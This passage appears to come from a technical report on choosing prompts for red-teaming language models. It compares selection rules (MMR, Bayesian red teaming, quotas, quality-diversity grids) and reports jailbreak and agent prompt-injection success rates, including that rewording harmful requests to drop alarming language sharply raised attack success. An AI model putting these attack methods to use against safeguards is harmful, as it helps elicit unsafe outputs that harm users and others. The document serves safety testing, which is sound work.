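A single exact duplicate reduces the determinant to 0, however varied the rest of the set, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues removed duplicates first. The determinant is also 0 whenever the set contains more items than the embedding has dimensions.

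They drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and compared each set's geometric diversity with the number of fault clusters it contained. In four of the six pairings, the rank correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. The relationship was consistent but weak, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in rank. Random sets differ little in diversity, so the result doesn't show what happens when a tester deliberately makes a set as diverse as possible.

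In preliminary tests, they found no significant correlation between diversity and the number of errors. This fits the idea that variety helps a tester find more faults without raising the success rate. They also found no reliable link between faults and neuron coverage, an older measure of how much of the network a set of tests activates.

### Adding uncertainty

Diversity alone doesn't favour inputs that are likely to fail. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) combined diversity with the classifier's uncertainty. If the classifier gives an image probabilities p for the possible classes, its uncertainty is 1 − Σp². This is 0 when the classifier is certain and 0.5 when it is split evenly between two classes.

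DeepGD has no equivalent of λ. It starts with 700 random selections and repeatedly recombines and alters them, favouring those with high average uncertainty and high geometric diversity. It then takes the selection closest to the best value of each measure, considering only those that no other selection beats on both.

The study scored each method by the number of fault clusters it found, as a share of the most it could have found with that many images. These are averages over the six pairings of classifier and dataset:

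| Selection | 100 images | 300 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% | 21% | 31% |
| Uncertainty alone | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Uncertainty and geometric diversity (DeepGD) | 47% | 58% | 72% |

Uncertainty accounts for most of the improvement over random choice, and diversity adds four or five points. At 100 images, the gain from diversity ranged from nothing on pictures of clothing to 14 points on one digit classifier. A second uncertainty measure, based on the probability of the most likely class, came within about two or three points of DeepGD on average. The study didn't test geometric diversity alone, so it can't show how much uncertainty adds to diversity.

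Both studies used image classifiers with ten classes, so their results are only a rough guide to language models. An image has one correct label, while a judge has to decide whether a language model's response is harmful. DeepGD also needs the classifier's output for every candidate before it selects any. That is reasonable when human labelling is the main expense, but a red team would have used its whole query budget by then.

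### Success rates and unique vulnerabilities

Evidence from language models comes mainly from studies that count attack techniques or combinations of labels. AutoPI offers a direct comparison of two search strategies, each limited to 529 attempts per scenario. One kept rewriting a strong existing attack. It broke 67.0% of the scenarios and its successes used 20 techniques. The other worked through the whole list of constructions, broke 42.9% and used 31 techniques. (These percentages are shares of scenarios, not of attempts.)

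The two kinds of measure can also disagree about which defence is best. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate this with figures from He and colleagues, who ran their attacker against three defences in two simulated environments for AI agents, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They counted a vulnerability as unique if its combination of harmful consequence, method and place of injection was new:

| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities |
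|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

The attacker has the lowest success rate against PI-Guard in both environments, but it finds the fewest unique vulnerabilities against MELON. MELON seems to do almost nothing on AgentDojo, although the vulnerability counts appear to cover both environments. The difference of six vulnerabilities between MELON and PI-Guard could be due to chance, since the attacker's search varies between runs.

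The answer also depends on what counts as a distinct failure. He and colleagues recorded six injection methods, and all six still worked against every defence, so a count by method shows no reduction. The count by consequence alone fell from 43 to between 37 and 40.

Their attacker has two parts, one that looks for new vulnerabilities and one that builds on those already found:

| Search | Success rate, AgentDojo | Unique vulnerabilities |
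|---|---|---|
| Building on known vulnerabilities | 45.5% | 24 |
| Looking for new ones | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Building on known vulnerabilities, which resembles similarity ranking, had a higher success rate than the other single strategy but less than a third of its variety. Combining the two did best on both measures, though the combination may have had the advantage of more tests, because each part proposes up to eight per round.

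### Scoring a selection with its own measure

MMR picks prompts partly for their distance from each other. If a tester finds that 100 prompts picked by MMR are further apart, in the same embedding, than 100 picked by similarity ranking, that is little evidence that the MMR prompts trigger more distinct failures. In Brouillette and colleagues' document experiment, the weight that spread the picks furthest apart also gave the lowest subtopic recall.

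Circularity can be harder to see when the score counts faults. DeepGD selected images with VGG-16 features, and the same features helped define the fault clusters used to score it. In the earlier study, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant positive correlation between the number of faults in a set and its coverage of image clusters in general. This makes it less likely that the shared features alone explain the link between diversity and faults.

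DeepGD's retraining test is more independent because it doesn't use the clusters. The researchers added 300 selected images to the training data and measured accuracy on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the test images. DeepGD's selections gave 38.0% of the improvement that training on all the altered images would have given, compared with 30.4% to 32.3% for three other methods.

AutoPI has a similar problem, since it builds attacks from a list of techniques and counts its successes with the same list. As a precaution, Damianakis and Psounis showed the labelling model only the text of each attack, not which attacker wrote it or what construction it was meant to use. They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to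 2.5.

Comparing equal numbers of successes doesn't remove every bias. On a smaller benchmark, with eight successes each, PIMiner's attacks contained 16.9 distinct techniques and AutoPI's 8.8. Each of PIMiner's attacks combined about five techniques, compared with fewer than two for AutoPI, and the count included every technique present, whether or not it had any effect. Missing labels can also distort the comparison, because the labelling model's safety filter blocked some requests. This excluded 10% of the scenarios PIMiner had broken on the main benchmark but far fewer of AutoPI's.

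### A fair comparison

Giving each method the same number of queries isn't enough to show that a selection rule works. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 47 vulnerabilities in one model with a search that required both varied prompts and coverage of six threat categories. The best of three alternatives found 23 with the same number of queries. But each method produced its own prompts, so the difference could come from better prompts as easily as from better selection.

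A comparison isolates the redundancy penalty only if every rule chooses from the same pool, with the same budget and judge. The simplest way to do this is to run the whole pool first and score every rule on the recorded results. With 2,000 prompts, five targets and three repeats, that takes 30,000 runs. A fixed pool also avoids differences in the computation used to write prompts, which can be large. One attempt by PIMiner used about 24 times as much computation as one by AutoPI.

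The known attacks should come from other, earlier systems. If they include hits on the target being tested, the relevance scores already contain some of the answers. MMR and similarity ranking should use identical relevance scores, so that only the penalty differs between them. The full set of rules would be:

| Rule | What a comparison with it tests |
|---|---|
| Random choice, repeated many times | Whether a rule does better than luck |
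| Similarity ranking (λ = 1) | Whether the redundancy penalty helps |
| Equal numbers from each category, ranked by similarity | Whether simple labels work as well as the penalty |
| MMR at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 | How much the result depends on the weight |

Failure labels should play no part in selection. People, or a model checked by people, should assign them after the runs, using the prompts and responses but without knowing which rule picked each prompt. Labelling failures separately by harm and by technique would show whether the best-scoring rule depends on how distinct failures are defined. If the category-balanced rule uses one set of labels to choose prompts, it should be scored on the other. If the developer can retrain the target, the repair check described above would give the best evidence that two failure modes are distinct.

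The main result is coverage at each budget, reported next to the attack success rate. Coverage at an equal number of hits is also useful, because it separates finding more hits from finding more varied ones. It shouldn't replace the main result, since a rule with very varied hits could still find few failure modes if it has few hits.

The researchers should report results for all four weights. If they recommend one, they should choose it using some targets and test it on others. They should also repeat the comparison with pools that contain different shares of near-copies, because that share strongly affected the results in document search.

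Several targets are necessary because the failures of a single target may happen to suit a particular rule. If two rules were equally good, a given rule would have a one in eight chance of winning on all of three targets, and a one in 32 chance of winning on all of five. Those odds assume that the targets are independent, so five versions of one developer's model would provide much weaker evidence than five models from different developers.

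## Relevance when the target is unknown

For an untested target, similarity to known attacks gives only a guess about which prompts will work. MMR can't correct that guess because it selects every prompt before any of them is run.

### A second target

In the six-prompt example, the first target failed on families A, B and C and handled d1 correctly. Suppose that a second target's developer has fixed families A and B, but the target still fails on C and also fails on D. The pool and the known attacks haven't changed, so MMR makes the same picks:

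| λ | Picks, in order | Distinct failures, first target | Distinct failures, second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a1, a2, a3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | a1, b1, a2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | a1, b1, c1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | a1, d1, c1 | 2 | 2 |

Prompt d1 wastes a query on the first target but reveals a failure on the second. The prompts selected at the two highest weights reveal no failures, because they all come from families that the developer has fixed.

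A tester who doesn't know which kind of target this is can still compare the weights. If p is the probability that the target behaves like the first one, λ = 0.5 finds 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p failures on average, and λ = 0.3 finds two for either kind of target. The higher weight is better only if p is above one half. Both figures assume that d1 is on the shortlist, since no weight can select a prompt that isn't.

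### Developers train against published attacks

Public safety-training data already contains known attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained their models on one such collection, Tülu 3, which includes attacks that people had used on real systems. They had to remove some of their planned test prompts because those prompts also appeared in the training data.

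Models also learn to refuse wording that looks like an attack. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, tested ten models on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 3.86%. When they reworded the requests to remove openly alarming language but keep the intent, the rate rose to 87.54%. On HarmBench it rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. The plain requests in AdvBench are not known attacks in the sense used here. But a red team that used such a list as its reference would give the highest relevance to the wording that models refuse most reliably.

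An attack's format may trigger refusals too. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first plainly and then wrapped in published attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, but three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train systems to recognise signs of an attack and refuse, even when the underlying request is harmless. The three systems may instead have misunderstood the disguised requests, or the judge may have misread the responses, since it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe.

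*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a model family. Better safety training could explain this, whether or not it included those attacks. Either way, an archive of attacks on older models becomes a less reliable guide to newer models over time.

Fixed wording seems to go out of date faster than the idea behind it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran fixed, published templates 46,956 times on each of two Anthropic models. They succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). Persuasion is also a published approach, but an attack model writes each prompt afresh. These prompts succeeded on 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. A prompt that uses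 a known attack's approach may therefore be worth running even if prompts that repeat its wording no longer are, but a general embedding does not separate approach from wording.

### Archives record what earlier testers tried

A prompt can get the same low relevance score because its approach doesn't work or because nobody has tried it. In the example, d1 has a relevance of 0.20 only because no known attack resembles it.

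Testers who reuse others' data also inherit the effects of those earlier testers' habits. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners who had reused existing datasets described narrow coverage, repetition and an uneven spread of risks. One said that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. Golchin and Wetter likewise found that more than 45% of AdvBench entries have a near-copy in the dataset at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school maths problems.

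This repetition is another reason to measure a prompt's relevance by its similarity to the closest known attack, since average similarity would favour prompts like the attacks that the archive repeats. Neither measure helps find approaches that are missing from the archive.

An attack may also be missing because the systems available at the time were too weak for it to work. *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes resisted attacks better than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated instructions and gave incoherent answers. A tester who recorded only successes would have discarded those attacks, even though they might work on a more capable model.

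### Targets differ

Even models with the same training data can fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues took 75 small models from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three training runs for each set. The runs on one set differed only in their random seed, which fixes a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Each answered 3,212 attack prompts 20 times. They then compared pairs of models by how often each prompt got past a refusal:

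| Difference between the two models | Correlation across prompts | Success of the first model's best prompts on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Order of safety-training examples | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Random seed of pretraining | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, and shows their success on the other model as a share of their success on the first. Most of the loss comes from the new training run, and different data adds little to it.

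The exact ranking of attacks is less stable than these figures suggest. Of the 91 attack templates in the prompts, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of model pairs when only the safety-training order differed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed differed. Past success therefore helped identify a promising tenth of the pool but was a poor guide to the best attack. Commercial targets are much larger, and their developers use different safety data, so attacks probably transfer less well between them.

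Franco's three models come from one developer and still have different weaknesses. These are success rates for two kinds of automated attack:

| Attack and subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Repeated rewriting, child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| One-shot persuasion, criminal and economic harm | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |

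A red team that used successes on Opus 4.8 as its known attacks would aim many of its prompts at cybersecurity, where both later models are strong. It might do less testing of persuasion about economic crime, which is one of Fable 5.1's main weaknesses. Fable 5.1 faced a different attack model from the other two, and a stronger attacker may explain part of its higher rate on persuasion, but can't explain why its child-safety rate fell.

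An attack can also work almost exclusively on one target. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained several attack models against Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google. One of them, which had no reward for variety, wrote nearly identical prompts. Those prompts worked 98% of the time on Gemma-2b-it and 91% on a Mistral model, but never on the nine other models tested. Prompts from an attacker trained to write varied ones worked 85% of the time on Gemma-2b-it and between 23% and 77% on the other ten. If the known attacks are all close variants of one that succeeded, their high success rate doesn't indicate how well they will work on a new target.

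Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that whether an attack transfers to a second model depends on how strong it was on the first and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Ordinary MMR uses neither factor, so it treats an attack that worked once in 200 attempts on an unrelated model the same as one that worked every time on the target's predecessor.

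### Bayesian red teaming

A tester who can read each response before choosing the next prompt can correct a bad guess. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, built an early method of this kind, called Bayesian red teaming. It gives each prompt u the score

**f(u) − λ · g(u)**

where f(u) is how badly the target fails on u, according to an automated judge, and g(u) is how much wording u shares with earlier hits. The judge's scale runs from −1 to 1, and any response above 0 counts as a failure. The formula resembles MMR's, but λ applies only to the penalty, so raising it gives more variety, and it can exceed 1.

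Nobody knows f(u) until the prompt has run, so the method predicts it with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that estimates an unknown score from the scores of similar items and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run 50 prompts chosen at random from the pool and record the judge's scores.
2. Fit the model to the results so far, using the prompts' embeddings.
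3. For every remaining prompt, calculate the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its total score would beat the best so far, with shortfalls counted as zero. A prompt can do well here because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is uncertain.
4. From the 200 best candidates, choose ten that differ from one another, and run them.
5. Adjust λ and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

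The six-prompt pool gives a simple picture of step 2. Suppose a1 is the only prompt run so far, every prediction started at 0 with a variance of 1, and text similarity measures how closely two prompts' scores go together. The new prediction for each prompt is its similarity to a1 multiplied by a1's score, and the remaining variance is one minus the square of the similarity:

| Prompt | Similarity to a1 | Prediction if a1 scored 0.8 | Prediction if a1 scored −0.8 | Remaining variance |
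|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2, a3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | −0.76 | 0.10 |
| b1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| c1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.91 |
| d1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.99 |

On the second target, a1 is a miss, so its rewordings drop to the bottom. The method runs d1 next because it has the highest prediction and the greatest uncertainty, and d1 is a hit. If d1 scores 0.8, the same calculation with both results puts c1 at −0.18, b1 at −0.27 and the rewordings at −0.76, so the third query goes to c1. The method has then found both of the target's failures in three queries without any initial relevance scores.

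The penalty g(u) compares a prompt only with earlier hits, whereas MMR's penalty also compares it with earlier misses. In Bayesian red teaming, a miss lowers the predicted scores of similar prompts but adds nothing to their penalty. A hit raises both the predicted scores and the penalty of similar prompts, and λ sets the relative weight of the two.

The tester sets a limit on how much wording the hits may share, measured by Self-BLEU, instead of choosing λ directly. After each batch, the method raises λ by 1% if the hits exceed the limit and lowers it by about 1% if they are comfortably below it. A limit is easier to explain than a weight, but λ changes slowly. Doubling it takes 70 consecutive increases, or 700 queries. A team with 200 queries has only 15 batches after the random start, so λ can rise by at most 16% and its starting value matters almost as much as in MMR.

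### Fixed and updated scores compared

Lee, Lee and colleagues compared their method with random choice and with a fixed ranking, which scored each prompt by how offensive its own text was and ran the highest-scoring ones. They also tested a version of Bayesian red teaming that included the offensiveness score among the model's inputs. These are attack success rates, with 20,000 queries for BlenderBot, 5,000 for Marv and Friend Chat, and 10,000 for GPT-3:

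| Target and pool | Random | Fixed offensiveness score | Updated, without offensiveness | Updated, with offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, questions written by Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| BlenderBot, questions written by OPT-66B | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% |
| BlenderBot, ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Marv, adversarial conversations | 35.5% | 85.4% | 76.3% | 88.1% |
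| Friend Chat, adversarial conversations | 10.7% | 40.8% | 40.4% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3, toxicity | 34.1% | 24.0% | 50.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-3, profanity | 24.1% | 19.4% | 40.4% | 46.8% |

BlenderBot was an open chatbot, and Marv and Friend Chat were chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The language models Bloom and OPT-66B generated the questions in two of the pools.

The fixed score was nearly as good as the updated method on Marv but worse than choosing at random on GPT-3. A tester with only the fixed score could not have predicted this difference, because nothing in the prompts indicates it.

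Lee, Lee and colleagues measured how well offensiveness predicted the judge's score on four of the BlenderBot pools, and found correlations from 0.24 to 0.46. Even on the Bloom questions, where the correlation was weakest, the fixed ranking found almost ten times as many hits as random choice. They didn't report the correlation for Marv or GPT-3.

Part of the difference between the targets may come from the judge. It scored the prompt and reply together for the chatbots but only the reply for GPT-3, so an offensive prompt to a chatbot could raise its own failure score whatever the chatbot said. The chatbot results may therefore overstate how well the fixed ranking works, and a red team should check whether its own judge has the same weakness.

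The two GPT-3 rows also suggest that a poor relevance score is worth keeping if the target's answers can correct it. For toxicity, a fixed ranking by offensiveness did worse than random selection, yet adding offensiveness to the updated method raised the success rate from 50.6% to 59.1%. The model could learn from the responses how offensiveness related to this target's failures. On the OPT-66B questions, learning from answers alone reached a success rate of only 11.4%, compared with 41.5% for the fixed score. Using both did at least as well as the fixed ranking in every comparison Lee, Lee and colleagues reported.

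The two methods probably tied on ConvAI2 because the pool contained few hits. The random success rate implies roughly 1,300 hits in about 116,000 prompts, so even a perfect selection of 20,000 could have reached a success rate of only about 6.4%. Both methods found about three-quarters of the available hits.

The updated method with offensiveness also found somewhat more varied hits than the fixed ranking. Its Self-BLEU, which is lower when texts are more varied, was 37.5 on Marv, compared with 39.9 for the fixed ranking. On GPT-3 toxicity, the figures were 19.6 and 24.0.

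### Limits of the comparison

Offensiveness doesn't measure similarity to known attacks, because an insulting question may resemble none of them and a politely worded attack may resemble one closely. The experiment therefore tests fixed relevance scores in general, and similarity ranking might have done better or worse on the same targets. The extra variety is also only in wording, so it may not mean more failure modes.

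The experiment also can't show how much the penalty contributed, because the updated method differs from the fixed ranking in its predictions, its preference for uncertain prompts and its varied batches as well as its penalty. Lee, Lee and colleagues tried a range of fixed values for λ, including 0, on the OPT-66B questions. But they used a version that also edits the prompts, and they recorded only the success rate and shared wording, so the penalty's effect on coverage remains unmeasured.

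A method that learns from a judge may also learn the judge's mistakes. For the version that edits prompts, Lee, Lee and colleagues asked people to check 500 of the prompts run on BlenderBot with the ConvAI2 pool. The judge had counted 224 of them as hits, and a majority of three raters agreed on 131, or 58.5%, so about two in five of the hits that guided the search were probably false. The raters' agreement was lower for two other attack methods, at 38.2% and 28.1%, so learning from the judge had not obviously made the problem worse.

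The targets were also much easier than today's. When one attempt in 200 succeeds, as for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition described earlier, 50 random prompts have a 78% chance of containing no hit. The method could still learn from the misses, because its judge gave graded scores, with a response close to a hit scoring higher than a firm refusal. If the judge only labelled responses as hits or misses, all 50 results would be identical and the method would have nothing to learn from.

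### Later methods that learn from answers

*Red-Bandit* (2025) learns which styles of attack suit a target instead of scoring individual prompts. It trains a separate attack model for each style and treats the choice among them as a bandit problem, balancing use of the style that has worked best so far against trying the others. It gradually sends more queries to the styles that work, and the results also show which styles the target is weak to. With enough queries for exploration, it had a higher success rate on AdvBench than earlier methods.

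Giving each style one score for all subjects needs far less data than making a separate prediction for every prompt. With 200 queries and ten styles, a tester could run each style ten times and still have half the budget left. But a style that works only on, say, medical questions may look weak overall.

The 2024 method from Lee, Kim and colleagues reuses prompts that their attacker model had generated for Gemma-2b-it. They ran these prompts on a new target and retrained the attacker on the ones that worked. On five new targets, the retrained attacker had a much higher success rate than the original attacker's prompts. The method saves work in developing attacks, but the tester still has to query the new target with the stored prompts before retraining.

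The closest successor to Bayesian red teaming is a method from Google DeepMind that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, describe. It also uses a Gaussian process, but starts from other models' results (the next section returns to these as a source of relevance) and updates the predictions with the target's answers. To find failures in a fixed pool, it first keeps the prompts that are likely enough to fail, then runs the one whose prediction is most uncertain. Suppose the cut-off is a predicted failure score of 0.5:

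| Prompt | Predicted failure | Variance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.02 | Likely to fail, but little left to learn |
| q | 0.60 | 0.15 | Run next |
| r | 0.30 | 0.25 | Below the cut-off |

Instead of penalising shared wording, ProEval's selection rule favours prompts with high uncertainty, which also discourages repeats. In the earlier example, running a1 reduced the variance of its rewordings from 1 to 0.10, so they would rank last among the prompts above the cut-off. The cut-off also excludes prompts that are merely unusual, which a strong MMR penalty tends to select. Unlike the penalty in Bayesian red teaming, ProEval's rule discourages repeats of both hits and misses.

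With 100 queries and a step that writes new questions, ProEval found failures about two to five times as often as other question-writing methods, and those failures varied more in meaning. But Huang and colleagues tested this on everyday reasoning and school maths, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target. Wrong maths answers are easier to recognise than unsafe responses, and far more common than successful attacks on a well-defended model.

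### Before any answers arrive

Some red teams must submit all their prompts at once, and every team has to choose a first batch. They can improve their guess about relevance by being selective about which known attacks they base it on. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on an earlier model from the same pretraining run are the best guide, if the developer discloses the connection. Otherwise, the team can look for models that behave like the target. Huang and colleagues group models by their results on existing benchmarks and use only those in the target's group. In one test, including dissimilar models raised the error in an estimated failure rate by a factor of up to 100. Their method gives no estimate when the group has fewer than three models, and a red team in that position has good reason to give relevance a low weight.

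A team can also spend part of the budget on prompts chosen at random. If a family makes up a share s of the pool and each of its prompts works, the chance of finding it with n random prompts is approximately 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For 50 prompts:

| Share of the pool | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hit | 5% | 39% | 64% | 92% |

If the attacks work only half the time, a family's share of the pool effectively halves, so 50 random picks have a 39% chance of finding a failure from a family with 2% of the pool. Random choice doesn't depend on the archive, but it favours large families. In a pool of 900 rewordings of one attack and 100 unrelated prompts, 50 random picks include about five of the unrelated prompts. If the tester first reduces the 900 rewordings to ten, 50 picks include about 45 of them.

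Random prompts use only a small share of a large query budget. The 50 in Bayesian red teaming were 1% of its smallest budget and 0.25% of its largest, but they would be a quarter of a 200-query budget.

A Gaussian process can be used to choose the first batch more deliberately. The variances in the earlier table depend only on which prompts have run, so they are the same whether a1 is a hit or a miss. To estimate a target's overall failure rate, ProEval picks the prompts that would most reduce the estimate's uncertainty, and this property lets it list them all in advance. In the six-prompt pool, again with text similarity in place of the link between scores, this rule first picks one of the three rewordings, because they make up half the pool, and then picks c1 and d1. These three prompts find two failures on each of the two targets without using relevance. The rule favours prompts that are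 informative about many others, so in a large pool it would neglect small families, as random choice does.

Random prompts also let the team test its relevance scores. It can split the first batch between random prompts and the most relevant ones, then compare their success rates. With 50 of each, a difference as large as Marv's (85.4% against 35.5%) would be obvious. The difference on GPT-3 toxicity (24.0% against 34.1%) would mean about 12 hits against 17, which could easily be chance. The team would need about 200 of each to be reasonably sure that its relevance scores were lowering the success rate. On a target that fails once in 200 attempts, 200 random prompts would produce only one hit on average, so a small team would have to choose its weight without this check.

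## Reserving places for each kind of failure

A tester can also limit near-copies without measuring similarity. The tester names the kinds of failure in advance, reserves places in the query budget for each, and fills them with the prompts most likely to succeed. This quota has no weight to set, and a large family of rewordings can fill only the places reserved for its own category. However, the tester needs a list of categories and a label for every prompt in the pool.

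### 500 prompts for 200 goals

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, made a close published comparison of quotas with a plain ranking. They wanted a fixed set of 500 attack prompts that would work on many models. They took 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, used published attack methods to write prompts for each goal, and ran the prompts on four small open models, which they call development models. They then chose 500 prompts by each of four rules:

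- **Random choice** ignores the results.
- **Ranking by success** takes the prompts that broke the most development models and settles ties at random.
- **Best prompt per goal** goes round the goals, giving each one place per round.
- **Combined selection** gives each goal one place, then fills the other 300 by success, whatever the goal.

The best-prompt-per-goal method also penalises redundancy. It counts only the development models a prompt breaks that earlier picks for the same goal did not. Suppose one prompt breaks models 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 1 and 2, and a third breaks only 4. Ranking by success puts the second prompt ahead of the third. Best prompt per goal picks the first and then the third, because the second breaks no new models. This is the same as the earlier coverage calculation, but with development models in place of failure modes, and it measures overlap by which models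 the prompts break rather than by how similar their text is.

Zhang and colleagues ran each selection on ten other models. Besides the attack success rate, they measured versatility:

**versatility = goals with at least one hit ÷ all goals, averaged over the models tested**

These are the results for attacks that consist of a single message, in percent:

| Rule | Attack success rate | Goals with a prompt in the selection | Versatility |
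|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.1 | 95 | 66.7 |
| Ranking by success | 81.8 | 77.5 | 66.9 |
| Best prompt per goal | 73.3 | 100 | 85.4 |
| Combined selection | 80.3 | 100 | 81.0 |

Ranking by success had a far higher success rate than random choice but almost the same versatility. On average it hit 86% of the goals it included, compared with 70% for random choice, but it left 45 of the 200 goals without a prompt, which offset that advantage.

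Reserving places lowered the success rate only slightly. Compared with ranking by success, combined selection had a success rate 1.5 points lower and versatility 14 points higher. Best prompt per goal raised versatility by another four points but lowered the success rate by seven more. Its scoring may explain the lower success rate. Once the picks for a goal have broken all four development models, every other prompt for that goal scores zero, so strong prompts no longer rank above weak ones.

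The results were different for attacks that unfold over several messages:

| Rule | Attack success rate | Goals with a prompt in the selection | Versatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.0 | 90.5 | 59.5 |
| Ranking by success | 77.5 | 89.5 | 76.1 |
| Best prompt per goal | 64.0 | 100 | 85.5 |
| Combined selection | 78.1 | 100 | 83.0 |

Here ranking by success also beat random choice on versatility, because the strongest prompts covered almost as many goals as a random sample. A plain ranking therefore narrows a selection only when its top-scoring prompts share a few goals, which a tester can check by counting the goals in the selection before running it.

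### What the comparison leaves open

Versatility measures the share of goals broken, which can differ from the number of distinct failure modes found. A goal is something an attacker wants, such as instructions for a particular crime. An attack approach might break 150 of the 200 goals through a single weakness that one repair could fix, and its versatility would still be 75%. Two approaches might also break the same goal for different reasons, and versatility would count that goal only once. The measure also favours the two rules that reserved places by goal, though a reserved place raises versatility only if its prompt works on a new model.

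None of the four rules compares texts, so none is MMR. Ranking by success also differs from ranking by similarity, because it uses each prompt's own record on four models. That record takes four runs per candidate, which is practical on small open models and leaves only 500 prompts to run on an expensive target.

The choice of development models mattered less than the previous section might suggest. When Zhang and colleagues removed both Llama models from the four development models, the success rate on a larger Llama model moved only from 93.8% to 93.6%. But when a target fails on more than nine prompts in ten, its success rate is a weak test of how the prompts were chosen. On a Llama model with an added defence, the rate fell by a fifth, from 7.0% to 5.6%, but this is a difference of seven hits in 500 and could be chance.

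### Dividing the budget

A quota also needs a rule for how many places each category gets. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing the weaknesses of language models, compared equal shares with shares in proportion to each category's size. Proportional shares worked better with 25 categories and 25 tests, where equal shares gave each category about one test. According to the paper, a reliable failure rate needs at least three tests per category. The difference was smaller with 50 or more tests, and with 100 or more, equal shares were slightly better because they did not neglect small categories.

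A red team that wants at least one hit per category has a different calculation. If each prompt in a category succeeds independently at a given rate, the chance of at least one hit is:

| Success rate in the category | 1 place | 3 places | 10 places | 30 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 14% |

With 200 queries and 20 categories, each category gets ten places. Ten is plenty for a weak target, and a tester could use more categories. On a target that fails once in 200 attempts, the tester would miss a real weakness in a category 95% of the time, so finding no failures in a category is little evidence that the target is safe there. The table also assumes that the prompts within a category are different enough to succeed or fail separately, but ten rewordings of one attack may reveal little more than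 a single prompt would.

Spreading tests out does not by itself produce more failures. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeated earlier image-classifier experiments on language models that analyse program code. On one task, 200 random tests found about 80 failures, and methods that divided the inputs into groups and sampled for diversity found about as many. A method that adapted to earlier results found 126. These counts do not distinguish between kinds of failure, so the grouped samples may still have been more varied.

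### A grid of categories

Quality-diversity search applies the same idea to writing prompts. It keeps a grid in which each cell stands for one combination of categories, usually a kind of harm and a style of attack, and stores the best prompt found for each cell. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how Rainbow Teaming, the method that brought such grids to red-teaming, fills them:

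1. Take a stored prompt and choose a cell for the new one.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell.
3. Run the new prompt on the target.
4. Have a judge compare the response with the one from the prompt already in the cell, and keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

Prompts compete only within their own cell, so a strong attack cannot replace a weaker one of another kind. A prompt that succeeds in one cell may still be rewritten to find an attack for another. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a similar grid for AI agents and counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out a harmful series of actions with its tools. A tester with a fixed pool of prompts can skip the rewriting, sort the prompts into cells and run the most relevant one from each.

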